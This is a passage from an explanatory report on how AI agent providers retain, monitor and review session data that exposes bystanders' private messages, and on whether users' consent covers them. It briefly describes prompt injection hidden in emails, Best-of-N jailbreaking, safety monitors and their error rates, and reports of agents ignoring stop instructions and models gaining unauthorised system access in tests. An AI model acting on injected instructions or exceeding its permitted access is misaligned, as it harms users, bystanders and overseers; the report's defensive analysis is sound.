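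Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* (copy of 18 March 2026), written while the tool was still in beta, states more directly that Anthropic by default deletes all screenshots from its back end within 30 days and keeps them until then to help enforce its usage policy. The two statements are consistent if "stored" in the newer one refers to the lasting copy that the developer manages. Anthropic's statement that its related browser tool does not retain page content "beyond standard API handling" supports this reading.

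In its November documentation, Anthropic says it does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except with Covered Models, but in June it gave API customers a retention limit of 30 days from receipt. The policy may have changed, or the November sentence may apply only to the special arrangements described around it. It is safer to assume that Anthropic keeps an ordinary API screenshot for up to 30 days.

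Under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for approved business customers, the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after returning the response, with stated exceptions. Anthropic lists computer use as eligible, so it should not still have a screenshot sent under ZDR once Claude has replied, although the developer may.

Anthropic may keep a bystander's data even when a customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. ZDR also does not cover some features, though Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using them. A document that an agent uploads through the Files API stays there until someone deletes it or it expires. Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic stores the state of each session, normally keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them.

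Zero data retention (ZDR) isn't available on Claude's personal plans, however sensitive the subscriber's inbox is. It also isn't available in the Team and Enterprise interfaces, apart from a separate offering for Claude Code.

The Covered Model rule removes ZDR from Anthropic's most capable models. By late November 2026, Anthropic had designated six: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic says in its computer use guide that the tool's ZDR eligibility excludes Covered Models, so when one of these models takes a screenshot of someone's inbox, Anthropic keeps the image along with the rest of the prompt.

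Anthropic introduced the rule on 9 June 2026 because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (copy of 26 July 2026) gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A classifier that checks one request at a time could miss the pattern. This is a convincing argument for keeping the attacker's prompts, but the rule also applies to an office assistant answering a client's email.

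A developer can avoid the rule by choosing a model that is not on the list, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, both of which can operate a computer. The developer also needs a workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) where Covered Models are unavailable, because Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace that has them. Screenshots sent to other models in such a workspace apparently lose ZDR protection too.

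The rule also applies when customers use the models through other companies' platforms. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Anthropic is offering eligible customers a temporary ZDR option for using the Fable models in their internal applications while it introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in storage the customer controls.

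OpenAI's API has similar retention rules with different exceptions (copy of 23 November 2026). OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API, which developers use for computer-use agents, also stores response data for at least 30 days by default. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI turns that storage off, so the developer's program presumably has to keep the session's earlier screenshots.

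OpenAI scans every image sent to the Responses API, including screenshots from its computer-use tool, for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention (ZDR). The classifier could mistakenly flag an innocent family photograph in a screenshot of someone's inbox, and OpenAI would then keep that screenshot.

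OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers, after notifying them in writing, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag, under an option it calls Safety Retention. ZDR can greatly shorten how long the provider keeps a bystander's data, but it does not guarantee that nothing remains.

### Transcripts an employer can keep

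On a work account, the employer may decide how long the record lasts. By default, Anthropic keeps business conversations until the organisation or its members delete them. An administrator can set a limit of 30 days or more, but it applies to the whole organisation, so a department that handles regulated data can't have a shorter limit than everyone else.

Claude Cowork sessions have separate retention rules when the employer uses the Compliance API, Anthropic's interface for corporate oversight. If a session runs on the employee's own machine, Anthropic keeps the transcript for the period the employer has chosen, or for six years if the employer hasn't set one (copy of 29 November 2026). The limit for these transcripts is 30 days if the organisation has enabled Anthropic's arrangements for US health data. Transcripts of remote sessions, which run in Anthropic's cloud, have no default limit.

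According to Anthropic's Chinese-language FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*, Anthropic captures the transcript of a "local" session when the session's requests reach the Claude API, without installing anything on the employee's computer. The word "local" is somewhat misleading because the transcript doesn't stay on that computer. Anthropic does not capture sessions covered by zero data retention (ZDR) this way.

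These transcripts can contain a lot of other people's correspondence. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record with prompts, responses and the content of tool calls, including web content. Anthropic doesn't mention screenshots there, so the transcript may hold only text. Even then, it would include a client's email if Claude quoted the email in its answer.

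An employer can also keep its own copy of session records, and Anthropic's retention schedule doesn't apply to that copy. In *Visibility*, Anthropic describes a fictional company, Pluto, that chooses a short retention period to suit its payments team. Before the records expire, Pluto's reviewer moves whatever Pluto must keep into the company's archive.

OpenAI also lets administrators set the retention period on its Enterprise and Edu plans. It said in 2025 that it removes deleted conversations from those accounts within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

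### One session, deleted on day 10

Suppose the friend runs her flight search on day 0 and deletes the session on day 10. Each row below assumes she used that product and gives the latest dates that follow from the provider's published rules.

| Latest date | Copy that should be gone | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Gemini chat with Keep Activity off and no feedback | The chat |
| Day 30 | Prompts in Anthropic's API, on a model that isn't Covered; OpenAI's API abuse logs | The request |
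| Day 40 | Claude session on a personal plan; ordinary ChatGPT chat | Her deletion |
| Day 100 | ChatGPT agent chat and screenshots | Her deletion |
| About 2 years | Inputs and outputs of a flagged Claude session | Not specified |
| About 3 years | Gemini chat that a human reviewed | Not specified |
| About 5 years | De-identified Claude training copy | Not specified |
| About 6 years | Employer's transcript of a local Cowork session, with no custom limit | Not specified |
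| About 7 years | Classification scores from a flagged Claude session | Not specified |

OpenAI would delete a cloud browser session in ChatGPT Work by day 40 if it applies its chat rule, or by day 100 if it applies the old agent rule. A Covered Model prompt sent through the API would be stored until at least day 30. If the friend used Gemini with Keep Activity on, deleting the chat would remove it from her activity record on day 10, but wouldn't remove a copy a reviewer had already examined.

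The five-year row is uncertain because Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat for future training but doesn't say whether it also erases the de-identified copy before the five years are up. The six-year figure is also uncertain because it is only the default for employers, who may have exported the transcript or set a shorter limit.

Her decision on day 10 determines when the copies due to be deleted by days 40 and 100 disappear. If she had waited a year, they would have lasted a year longer. Her decision doesn't affect the API copies, and it probably has little effect on how long a flagged session is kept. The woman whose diagnosis was on the screen has no delete option for any of these copies.

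### A court order that overrode deletion

Every provider makes an exception to its deletion rules when the law requires it to keep data. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI obtained an order requiring the company to preserve a very large amount of user data that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the company's side of the dispute, which it calls "baseless".

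The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without ZDR. OpenAI had to keep even deleted chats, which it would normally have removed within 30 days. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu accounts. It also did not cover API customers using ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve.

OpenAI doesn't mention Operator or ChatGPT agent in its account. Both were available to Pro subscribers during part of that period, so their sessions may have come under the order. Whether the order covered screenshots is less certain. OpenAI says the plaintiffs asked it to preserve "all output data", which might not include screenshots sent to the model as input, but it also describes the order as covering consumer ChatGPT and API content in general.

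OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an update on 22 October, the company said it would keep storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because The New York Times was still demanding it. It also said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom indefinitely.

If someone's email appeared in a covered session that spring or summer, OpenAI may therefore have kept its copy for many months after the user deleted the session. OpenAI said it stored the material in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

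## Which automated systems and people examine session records

Software checks an agent session while it runs. A person may read the session afterwards if a classifier flagged it, if the user sent feedback or asked for support, or if the provider wants to improve its models. Several programs could process the woman's diagnosis, captured while her friend looked for a flight confirmation, and a stranger could then read it.

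### Checks while the agent works

If the friend used Claude in Chrome, one classifier checked incoming content for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page, an email or a document. Another classifier checked Claude's actions before they ran. Anthropic considers prompt injection the biggest risk of using Claude in Chrome.

The content classifier has to scan other people's messages because an attack can arrive by email. Anthropic says it scans "all untrusted content entering Claude's context", which presumably includes everything in an inbox. This protects correspondents as well as the user. In one of Anthropic's examples, an email contains invisible instructions for Claude to retrieve and share the user's bank statements, and an attacker could just as easily ask for messages from the user's friends.

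The action check depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (copy of 12 November 2026) lists three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks the user before each action. In "Automatically approve", Claude keeps working while a safety check screens each action for signs of prompt injection or data theft and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause and its actions aren't automatically checked.

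"Automatically approve" is the mode in which the check can see the latest screenshot and Anthropic can keep an extra copy. It is the default in the Cowork side panel, so a user who has never opened the menu is in that mode.

Switching to manual approval probably avoids that copy, though the screenshot still becomes part of the conversation. Skipping approvals should avoid it too, but is a poor way to protect privacy because, without the check, a successful attack is more likely to send the inbox to someone malicious.

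When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking permission for every step. Anthropic doesn't say whether a blocked action can also alert its staff to the session.

In January 2025, OpenAI published error rates for the monitor that could pause Operator. The monitor missed one of 77 attempted injections and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. If false alarms occurred at random, a harmless session of 30 screens would have roughly a one in ten chance of triggering one. They probably cluster on certain kinds of page, so the chance would be lower for most sessions. A false alarm paused the task, and OpenAI did not say that it also sent the screen to a reviewer.

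OpenAI describes fewer checks for its current cloud browser (copy of 28 November 2026). Besides the model that vets sign-in requests, it describes an "Auto approve" setting, in which ChatGPT reviews the address of each new website and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. OpenAI mentions safeguards against prompt injection but doesn't explain them, so it is unclear whether a separate model still reads every screen.

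### From a flag to a reviewer

Some misuse looks harmless when each action is viewed alone. A user who asks Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. This example comes from *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 account by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues of how Anthropic monitored developers' use of its computer-use tool.

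A model first summarised each exchange with Claude. An exchange could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the small units in which a model processes its input), including images, and the summary reduced it to a few hundred. The summary recorded what the user wanted and any real-world effects. The system then combined many summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on the overall pattern that cited representative exchanges. A harm rating helped determine which cases went to a human reviewer.

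The reviewer read the report first. If it seemed to show a violation, the reviewer read the prompts it cited and a random sample of others. A confirmed violation could lead to a warning or a ban.

The random sample matters for bystanders because a computer-use prompt contains screenshots. Suppose the friend's agent ran on this system, and she also had it post the same advertisement on dozens of online marketplaces. Limited advertising spam was the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen, apart from deliberate testing. The reviewer would read the advertising sessions because the report cited them. If the random sample came from the same account, it could also include the inbox, with the woman's name and subject line, even though nobody suspected anything in that session.

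The sample lets the reviewer check whether the report describes the account fairly, which could save an innocent user from a ban. But it also means that a correspondent's privacy can depend on what the user has been doing in unrelated sessions.

The summaries probably reduce how much people read, because a reviewer who dismisses a case after reading the summary doesn't need to open a screenshot. Anthropic applied the same access controls to summaries as to the original text.

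Members of Anthropic's safeguards team also read original exchanges, including some from real customers, to check the summaries against them. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% sufficiently complete. The researchers don't say whether a classifier had flagged those exchanges first.

This procedure dates from nearly two years ago and covered the API, so Anthropic may handle Claude in Chrome differently. OpenAI described its process for Operator much more briefly, saying it would act against users who broke its rules and use what its investigators learned to improve automated detection.

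### Who may read a session, and why

The providers' rules for human access differ by product and by type of customer:

| Provider and account | Who may read content | Stated purposes | Access log described | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Authorised staff and service providers | Abuse or security incidents; support; legal matters; model improvement unless the user opts out | Yes | 5 September 2026 |
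| Anthropic: personal plans | Designated Trust & Safety staff; a small number of model training staff | Enforcing the usage policy; feedback; training if the user allows it | No | Undated |
| Anthropic: Covered Models, for certain customers who otherwise have ZDR | A small set of approved reviewers | Safety review, for example after a flag | Yes, tamper-proof | 23 October 2026 |
| Google: Gemini Apps | Trained reviewers, including service providers | Improvement if Keep Activity is on; safety and feedback even if it is off | No | 5 May 2026 |

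For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI listed screenshots among the material that staff and contractors could view. It limited access to people who needed it for their work, trained them in security and privacy first, and logged every access. The log makes it easier to catch misuse, such as an employee looking up a celebrity's session. OpenAI doesn't say that users or the people who write to them can see the log.

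Users could opt out of model improvement but not the other three purposes. Support access at least began with a request from the user. If the friend asked support why the flight search had failed, an agent might see the woman's message.

OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention human review. Its general rules for consumer services presumably apply, and these also let authorised staff and service providers read user content for specified reasons. OpenAI says it may send selected portions of content to service providers for safety and for data annotation, in which people label examples that can help train or evaluate a model.

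Anthropic says that by default its employees can't access conversations on personal plans unless the user has agreed to share the conversation as feedback or designated members of the Trust & Safety team need it to enforce the usage policy.

Model training is a third route to human review. Anthropic says in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that a small number of people involved in model training can access data from users who allow training. It removes the link to the user's ID before any review. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged by a safety classifier for safety research and to improve its internal safety models. A user who reads only the first account could reasonably conclude that no one in model training sees conversations.

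Anthropic makes its most specific promises about the Covered Models, whose prompts it must keep by default for safety work. It says that staff can't read retained conversations by default, that human review happens only through a controlled access path, and that every access is recorded in a tamper-proof log, which reviewers can't suppress. A flag is one example of what can open the path, so there may be others.

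Those promises apply only to organisations that normally have zero data retention (ZDR) but must accept retention to use these models, whether they reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic excludes organisations if it has told them they can use its Fable models with ZDR. It also says that personal plans are unaffected because it already retains their conversations.

So this description of the controlled path and the log doesn't cover the friend's session if she uses a Covered Model on a personal plan. It also doesn't seem to cover an ordinary business customer that never had ZDR. Anthropic may well use the same controls for everyone, but it doesn't promise to in this description. On its page about personal plans, Anthropic mentions strict controls and need-to-know access, but not a log.

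Google says human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones that Google uses to improve its models. If a user turns off Keep Activity, Google leaves their future chats out of this work unless they send feedback. But Google still uses those chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

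Google's remote browser for Gemini Agent requires Keep Activity, so its users can't choose the more limited kind of review. Google also asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In an agent session, confidential information may already be on the page, and someone other than the user may object to a reviewer seeing it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for manual review, even under ZDR, because the law requires it to report apparent abuse material. A person has to be able to look at the image to avoid reporting an innocent family photograph or missing a real victim. That victim is also a bystander and has far more to gain than to lose from the review.

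On ChatGPT, a match can lead to a warning or an account suspension, and users can ask for a review, according to OpenAI's *Privacy and policies*. If the classifier wrongly flags a photograph of a friend's children, the user can contest the suspension, but the children's parents may never know that a reviewer saw the photograph.

### The case for examining many sessions together

A provider that checked each request separately and then discarded it could miss attacks spread across many requests, as well as repeated jailbreak attempts. For example, an attacker could divide a break-in among fifty requests and several accounts. The attacker might ask how a login system works in one request, ask for help with a script in another, and tell the agent to sort a list of employees in a third. A system administrator might make any of these requests, so only someone who can compare them is likely to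 see the attack.

OpenAI gives similar examples, including people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that effective detection requires keeping data long enough to compare activity over time and across accounts. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks.

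Some of that misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief who logs in with an employee's credentials looks like the employee, and the provider may notice only if it knows how the employee usually uses the account.

The agent can also be the problem, as in OpenAI's example of a system that continues to act after someone tells it to stop. A reviewer who saw only the last action might find nothing wrong with it, because the instruction to stop came earlier. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, all during tests rather than customers' sessions.

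Anthropic says that people who review flags can confirm real misuse and clear false positives, even though automated review is improving. Without human reviewers, a provider would have to ban people based only on a classifier's output or let more offenders continue.

Session review can also protect bystanders, because the targets of phishing, fraud and extortion have often never used the agent involved. If someone uses an agent to send fake invoices to pensioners, the pensioners benefit when a reviewer reads the session and closes the account.

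### What a reviewer needs to see

These are strong reasons to keep some record of sessions and compare them. They don't all require a reviewer to read bystanders' names and messages.

A reviewer looking for a click farm or repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards mostly needs the user's instructions and the agent's actions. Detecting a stolen account depends largely on when, where and how somebody used it. The name of someone who emailed the account holder will rarely matter in either case.

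Prompt injection is harder, because the attack may be inside a bystander's email. The classifier has to read the text, but it can do so while the session runs. A person who later checks whether the flag was correct probably needs to see the suspicious message and what the agent did next, but not the other 24 senders visible in the inbox.

Investigating fraud or harassment can require more information about a bystander, because she may be the victim and her replies may be the evidence. The reviewer could still often start with a version that replaces her name with a label such as "Person A". The label would have to stay the same across sessions and accounts so that the reviewer could see, for example, that five accounts were targeting one woman. The provider will need her real name if it has to contact the police, but that happens later and in a small number of cases.

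The same approach would work for many agent errors. If an agent sends an email to the wrong person, a reviewer needs to know that the intended and actual recipients were different people, but usually not who they were.

A court may order a provider to preserve session records as they are, and altering them could destroy evidence. People working on a legal case may therefore need the original records, which justifies giving them access to the ones that case covers.

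Model improvement is the weakest reason to show reviewers real personal data. A reviewer judging whether an agent clicked the right button needs a realistic inbox, but invented senders and subject lines would usually work just as well. Masking can damage some examples, such as those where the agent confused two people with similar names, and replacing text in millions of screenshots would cost money and introduce errors. These problems justify accepting some imperfect masking, but they don't justify having a contractor read a real diagnosis to help an agent find flight confirmations.

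The providers' plans for business customers suggest they can do much of the safety work without reading content themselves. OpenAI is testing a system that gives its staff only a limited safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends flags to the customer and doesn't require review by Anthropic employees.

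Under that arrangement, a person still reviews flagged material, but at a different company. Anthropic says that many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted flags reviewed by their own staff, who already have the training and clearance to see such material. A client who writes to a bank may prefer a bank employee to an outside reviewer. Someone who writes to a friend's work address might prefer an outside reviewer, because an internal one could be the friend's colleague.

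Businesses have better options for limiting human review than consumers do, even though personal inboxes probably contain more messages about illnesses and divorces than a company's purchasing system does. OpenAI's system is for eligible business and API customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the settings for personal ChatGPT plans are unchanged. Anthropic's version is also for businesses, which must opt into fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

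### What contractors heard in 2019

Voice assistants offer a precedent. In July 2019, the Flemish broadcaster VRT NWS reported that it had listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings obtained from someone who worked for a Google subcontractor. In 153 of them, the device had started recording without a clear command. The recordings included private conversations, and some contained enough information for the journalists to find the people in them. One couple recognised the voices of their son and grandchild.

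Google said at the time that its language experts reviewed about 0.2% of audio clips and that the clips were separate from users' accounts. It also told reviewers not to transcribe background conversations. The journalists could still identify people from details in the recordings. Gemini chats that quote a signed email can also identify people, even after Google disconnects the chats from the user's account.

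Later that month, the Guardian reported that contractors who graded recordings from Apple's Siri regularly heard medical discussions, business deals and couples having sex. The paper's source, one of those contractors, said the Apple Watch was among the devices that most often recorded by accident. Apple said it reviewed less than 1% of daily Siri activations. It suspended the programme in August 2019, then limited listening to its own employees and to recordings from users who opted in.

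The bystanders in those recordings were mostly people who happened to be near a device that misheard something. An agent, however, captures other people's messages as part of its normal work. A screenshot of an inbox can also name 25 people at once, so a reviewer can identify them without recognising a voice. But software can find and mask a printed name more easily than it can disguise a familiar voice, so providers now have a better chance of protecting bystanders before anyone reviews the material.

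Both cases show that ordinary quality control can expose bystanders' information to contractors, and that contractors can take the material outside the company. Neither shows that people who review agent sessions misuse what they read. In both cases, the public learned the details from workers.

### What the providers don't publish

Google and Apple answered those reports with rough percentages. The published rules for agent sessions contain only general descriptions. Google says that reviewers see a "subset" of chats, OpenAI refers to a limited number of authorised personnel, and Anthropic refers to a small set of approved reviewers. Even if the companies gave the size of these teams, that wouldn't show how many sessions people read, because a small team can read a great many in a year.

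Transparency reports don't show how many sessions people read. Anthropic's figures include banned accounts, appeals and reports of child abuse material, while OpenAI reports on child safety and government requests for data. Readers can't calculate the number of sessions read from these totals, because a classifier may trigger a ban without anyone opening a screenshot, and a reviewer may read twenty screenshots before deciding that the user did nothing wrong.

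OpenAI names some contractors for its business products. Its *Sub processor list* includes TaskUs, an outsourcing company that handles customer support and, in the Philippines, moderates content from the API and ChatGPT Business. The entry doesn't specify whether TaskUs moderators see screenshots from agent sessions. For consumer products, OpenAI's rules on human access refer only to "trusted service providers".

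In July 2026, Anthropic's page of rules for Covered Models included two references to a technical white paper on the risks to retained data and the privacy controls around it. Anthropic had removed both references by 23 October, but the paper may still be available and may give more detail about the controls.

The providers also don't say whether they mask bystanders' data before a person reads a session. Anthropic comes closest because it promises to filter training data, but it doesn't say whether it does this before review. It makes no such promise for conversations that its staff read to enforce the usage policy.

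## Whether a user's agreement covers the other people on the screen

A woman emailed her friend about a diagnosis, and the friend later used an AI agent to search her inbox for a flight confirmation. When the friend signed up for the agent, she accepted the provider's terms and could change a few settings. The woman was not part of that agreement, so any agreement that covers her message has to come from her friend.

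Online services mostly handle privacy through notice and choice, in which a company tells people what it will do with their information and they can refuse. Many users click past the notice, but they get the chance to read it. Whether the other people on the screen get that chance depends on how their information reached the user.

### Notice and choice for four bystanders

Nobody told the woman with the diagnosis about the session, and it is hard to see how the provider could have. The provider learns her address only by capturing it, and writing to everyone whose address appears on a screen would mean using their data for another purpose. Her friend could have told her, but had no particular reason to think of her while looking for a flight.

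She couldn't have refused either, because she sent the email two days before the session. If she had known that her friend used an agent, she could have phoned instead, or kept the illness out of the subject line. But she couldn't have done anything about emails she had sent years ago, which the agent can find just as easily. She expected her friend to read the message and probably knew that a mail service would store it, but she probably didn't imagine an AI company's contractor reading it.

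A co-author of a shared document has slightly more information. She can often see who has access, and Google warns Gemini users that changes to shared content may be visible to anyone who can open it. She may notice if an agent rewrites her paragraph, although the change will probably appear under the user's name. If the agent only reads the document, she may see nothing unusual.

Her main way to refuse is to restrict the document. If she owns it, she can remove the user's access, but that would also end the collaboration. Otherwise she has to ask. But she expected other people to read, copy and change her text, so she has less reason than the woman with the diagnosis to object when an agent reads the draft. Margin comments are more sensitive. Someone who writes "Tom's figures look wrong again" is talking to the few people working on the report, and Tom is a bystander too.

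In a group chat, one member's agent can capture what everybody wrote, including people who left the group before she started using the agent. The others may know about an agent that takes part openly, as Claude Tag does in Slack, but they get no sign when a member's agent reads the chat in her browser or through ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin. Apple encrypts iMessage conversations between the participants' devices, so members could reasonably expect that no other company sees the text. The agent can still read the messages because the member's Mac has already decrypted them.

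A member who objects can leave the group or persuade it to ban agents. But a ban fails if one person ignores it, and the others would struggle to find out.

Organisations that deal with patients or customers usually have a privacy notice, often because the law requires one. The notice may mention software suppliers in general terms. A patient expects staff to read her record and keep it confidential, but even if she reads the notice, she may not realise that a receptionist's agent takes screenshots of the record. She also can't easily refuse if she needs treatment and the clinic has only one records system.

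But the clinic can refuse on her behalf. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's arrangements for US health data, Claude in Chrome is off by default (copy of 29 November 2026). An owner can turn it on, but Claude can't open any site until an owner allows specific sites or changes the default rule. Even then, the extension falls outside the Business Associate Agreement, the contract in which a supplier accepts duties to protect health information under US law. Anthropic recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data.

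A patient at a clinic that has set this up is therefore better protected than someone who writes to a friend. The patient loses that protection if the receptionist uses her personal subscription at work. It also doesn't cover a customer whose address and complaints are in the inbox of a plumber who works alone.

### What providers tell users about other people

Anthropic gives the bluntest warnings, and advises users to keep the extension away from sites with other people's personal information. It also forbids Claude to gather or scrape facial images, though a screenshot can still include the profile photographs beside a list of messages. Anthropic says users remain responsible for what Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including "data accessed or modified".

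In July 2026 Anthropic spelled out more of that responsibility in the privacy policy for its personal plans. ConductAtlas, a website that sets the old and new versions side by side, shows two relevant additions. Data that Claude retrieves from a third-party service now "becomes part of your Inputs". Users who tell Claude to retrieve or act on information are responsible for having the necessary rights, permissions or authority, and should make sure that giving Claude access to a service doesn't breach any confidentiality obligations.

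Anthropic didn't draw much attention to the new responsibility. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarises such changes, doesn't mention it, though it does mention new details about what Anthropic receives when Claude completes tasks.

Treating retrieved data as the user's input has an odd result in an agent session. The friend typed only a request about a flight, but when the agent opened the list of messages, the woman's subject line counted as something the friend had submitted. The friend is then responsible for having permission to submit it.

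The permission can also last a long time. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* highlights a clause under which some integrations give Claude access "on an ongoing basis" until the user switches them off. Permission given this autumn could therefore cover someone who first writes to the user next spring.

OpenAI's terms of use put a similar burden on users. In an undated copy of the terms, users "represent and warrant" that they have all the rights, licences and permissions needed to provide their input. That wording suits someone who uploads a photograph she didn't take. It is much harder to apply to an inbox, because the user would have to know whose messages the agent would see and ask each of those people first.

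Clauses like these help settle whether the company or its customer is to blame if a bystander complains, but the bystander learns nothing from them. If the friend promises OpenAI that she has the woman's permission, that promise doesn't count as permission from the woman.

In its help page for ChatGPT agent (copy of 5 September 2026), OpenAI warned that the agent could reach sensitive emails and files, and told users to consider how sensitive a site was before logging in. It focused mainly on the danger of attackers tricking the agent, and didn't mention that the emails and files might concern somebody else. OpenAI says more about other people in its advice on Computer History, where it mentions their agreement.

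OpenAI's privacy policies have no obvious place for someone who appears in another person's session. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 4 June, describes the personal data the company collects as data "relating to you" and counts data from connected services as content the user provides. It does mention people without accounts in connection with address books. If a user uploads her contacts, OpenAI checks which of them use its services and tells her if any of the others sign up later. The company also develops its models using publicly available information from the internet, which can include information about anyone. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, sorts the data the company collects in much the same way.

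Google is more open about what happens (page updated 5 May 2026). It acknowledges, when explaining its legal grounds in Europe, that it processes "personal data about others", and gives the example of a request to summarise an email from a named contact. It asks users to respect others' rights and to get permission before recording anyone in a live conversation with Gemini, but it doesn't ask them to get the contact's permission before Gemini reads the email. This may be because a person in the same room is easier to ask, though an email about a diagnosis is at least as private as a recording of small talk.

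Google also warns that some of the page content Gemini in Chrome uses "might not be visible to you", which makes it hard for a user to decide whether she may share that content.

Anthropic has a separate notice for people who don't use its products. It published the notice in December 2024 as a notice on model training and renamed it the "Non-User Privacy Policy" in September 2025. Anthropic says there that it may "incidentally" process these people's data, and it lists rights they may have, including deletion and objection (copy of 2 December 2026). Most of the notice concerns training, and Anthropic doesn't mention screenshots from agent sessions. The woman with the diagnosis would also have no reason to look for the notice unless she suspected that her friend uses Claude.

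Anthropic says in the notice that ClaudeBot, the crawler that collects public web pages for training, doesn't open password-protected pages. But Anthropic also trains on the inputs of users who allow it, and an agent's inputs include pages behind a login. An email that the crawler can't reach can therefore enter the training data, subject to whatever filtering Anthropic applies, if its recipient left the training setting on and an agent opened the email.

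### Following the advice and still using an agent for email

Anthropic's advice, taken literally, rules out nearly every inbox, and asking correspondents for permission instead wouldn't be much more practical for the friend. The tenant who wanted an agent to answer her landlord would have had to ask 34 people, several of whom would probably have found the request stranger than the screenshot. She also couldn't have listed them without first opening the inbox, the thread and the document.

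The friend could realistically follow part of the advice. She could forward flight confirmations and receipts to a second email account and let the agent use only that one. A separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, which Anthropic recommends, would make this easier. She could also close her main inbox before opening the side panel.

She could add a line to her email signature saying that an AI assistant helps with her mail. This would notify people who write to her often and give them some choice about what to send next. The line wouldn't reach anyone she hasn't replied to, and it would come too late for anything already in the inbox.

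If the friend had used the second account, the woman's diagnosis would have stayed out of the session, but the friend would have lost much of what people want from an email agent, such as finding out which messages still need an answer. Anthropic presumably expects many Gmail users to accept the risk. It has warned those users and made them responsible for the problem, but their correspondents are no better protected.

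### What a recipient may do with a message

One can reasonably argue that the friend's agreement should be enough. People who send an email give up most of their control over it. The recipient can print it, read it aloud to her husband or ask a secretary to deal with it, and few people would expect her to get the sender's permission each time. On this view, asking an agent to deal with it is no different from asking a secretary. Mail services also already scan incoming messages for spam and malware, so software had probably examined the email about the diagnosis before the friend saw it.

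Requiring every sender's consent would also let any sender veto how the recipient handles her own mail. A blind user, or one who can no longer type, may depend on an agent to read and answer messages. A rule that let an ex-husband take that help away by refusing consent would be hard to defend.

This is a good argument against requiring consent for every message, but a less convincing one that the woman has nothing to complain about, because the agent differs from both the secretary and the spam filter in ways she might care about.

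Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers a way to compare them. People share information in a particular setting, such as a friendship or a doctor's surgery, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. A transfer that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never strictly secret. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, list five features of a transfer that the norms depend on: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the "transmission principle", which covers the terms on which the information passes. The two transfers of the woman's diagnosis compare as follows:

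| Feature | The woman's email | The agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | A diagnosis | The diagnosis, as it appears in the subject line |
| Person it is about | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | Her friend, through the agent |
| Recipient | Her friend, with a mail service carrying the message | The provider, and possibly its reviewers |
| Terms | Discretion between friends | The provider's rules on storage, safety checks and training |

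The sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed. A spam filter changes much less. The mail service already has the message, and it scans for a purpose that most senders know about and share, since they also want their mail to arrive among messages worth reading. (Scanning for advertising has been more contentious and has reached the American courts.)

A secretary who reads her employer's letter is, like the agent, a new recipient. But she works for the person who received the letter and normally owes that person discretion. Unlike the secretary, the company that runs the agent may also keep copies of what it sees and use them to train other models.

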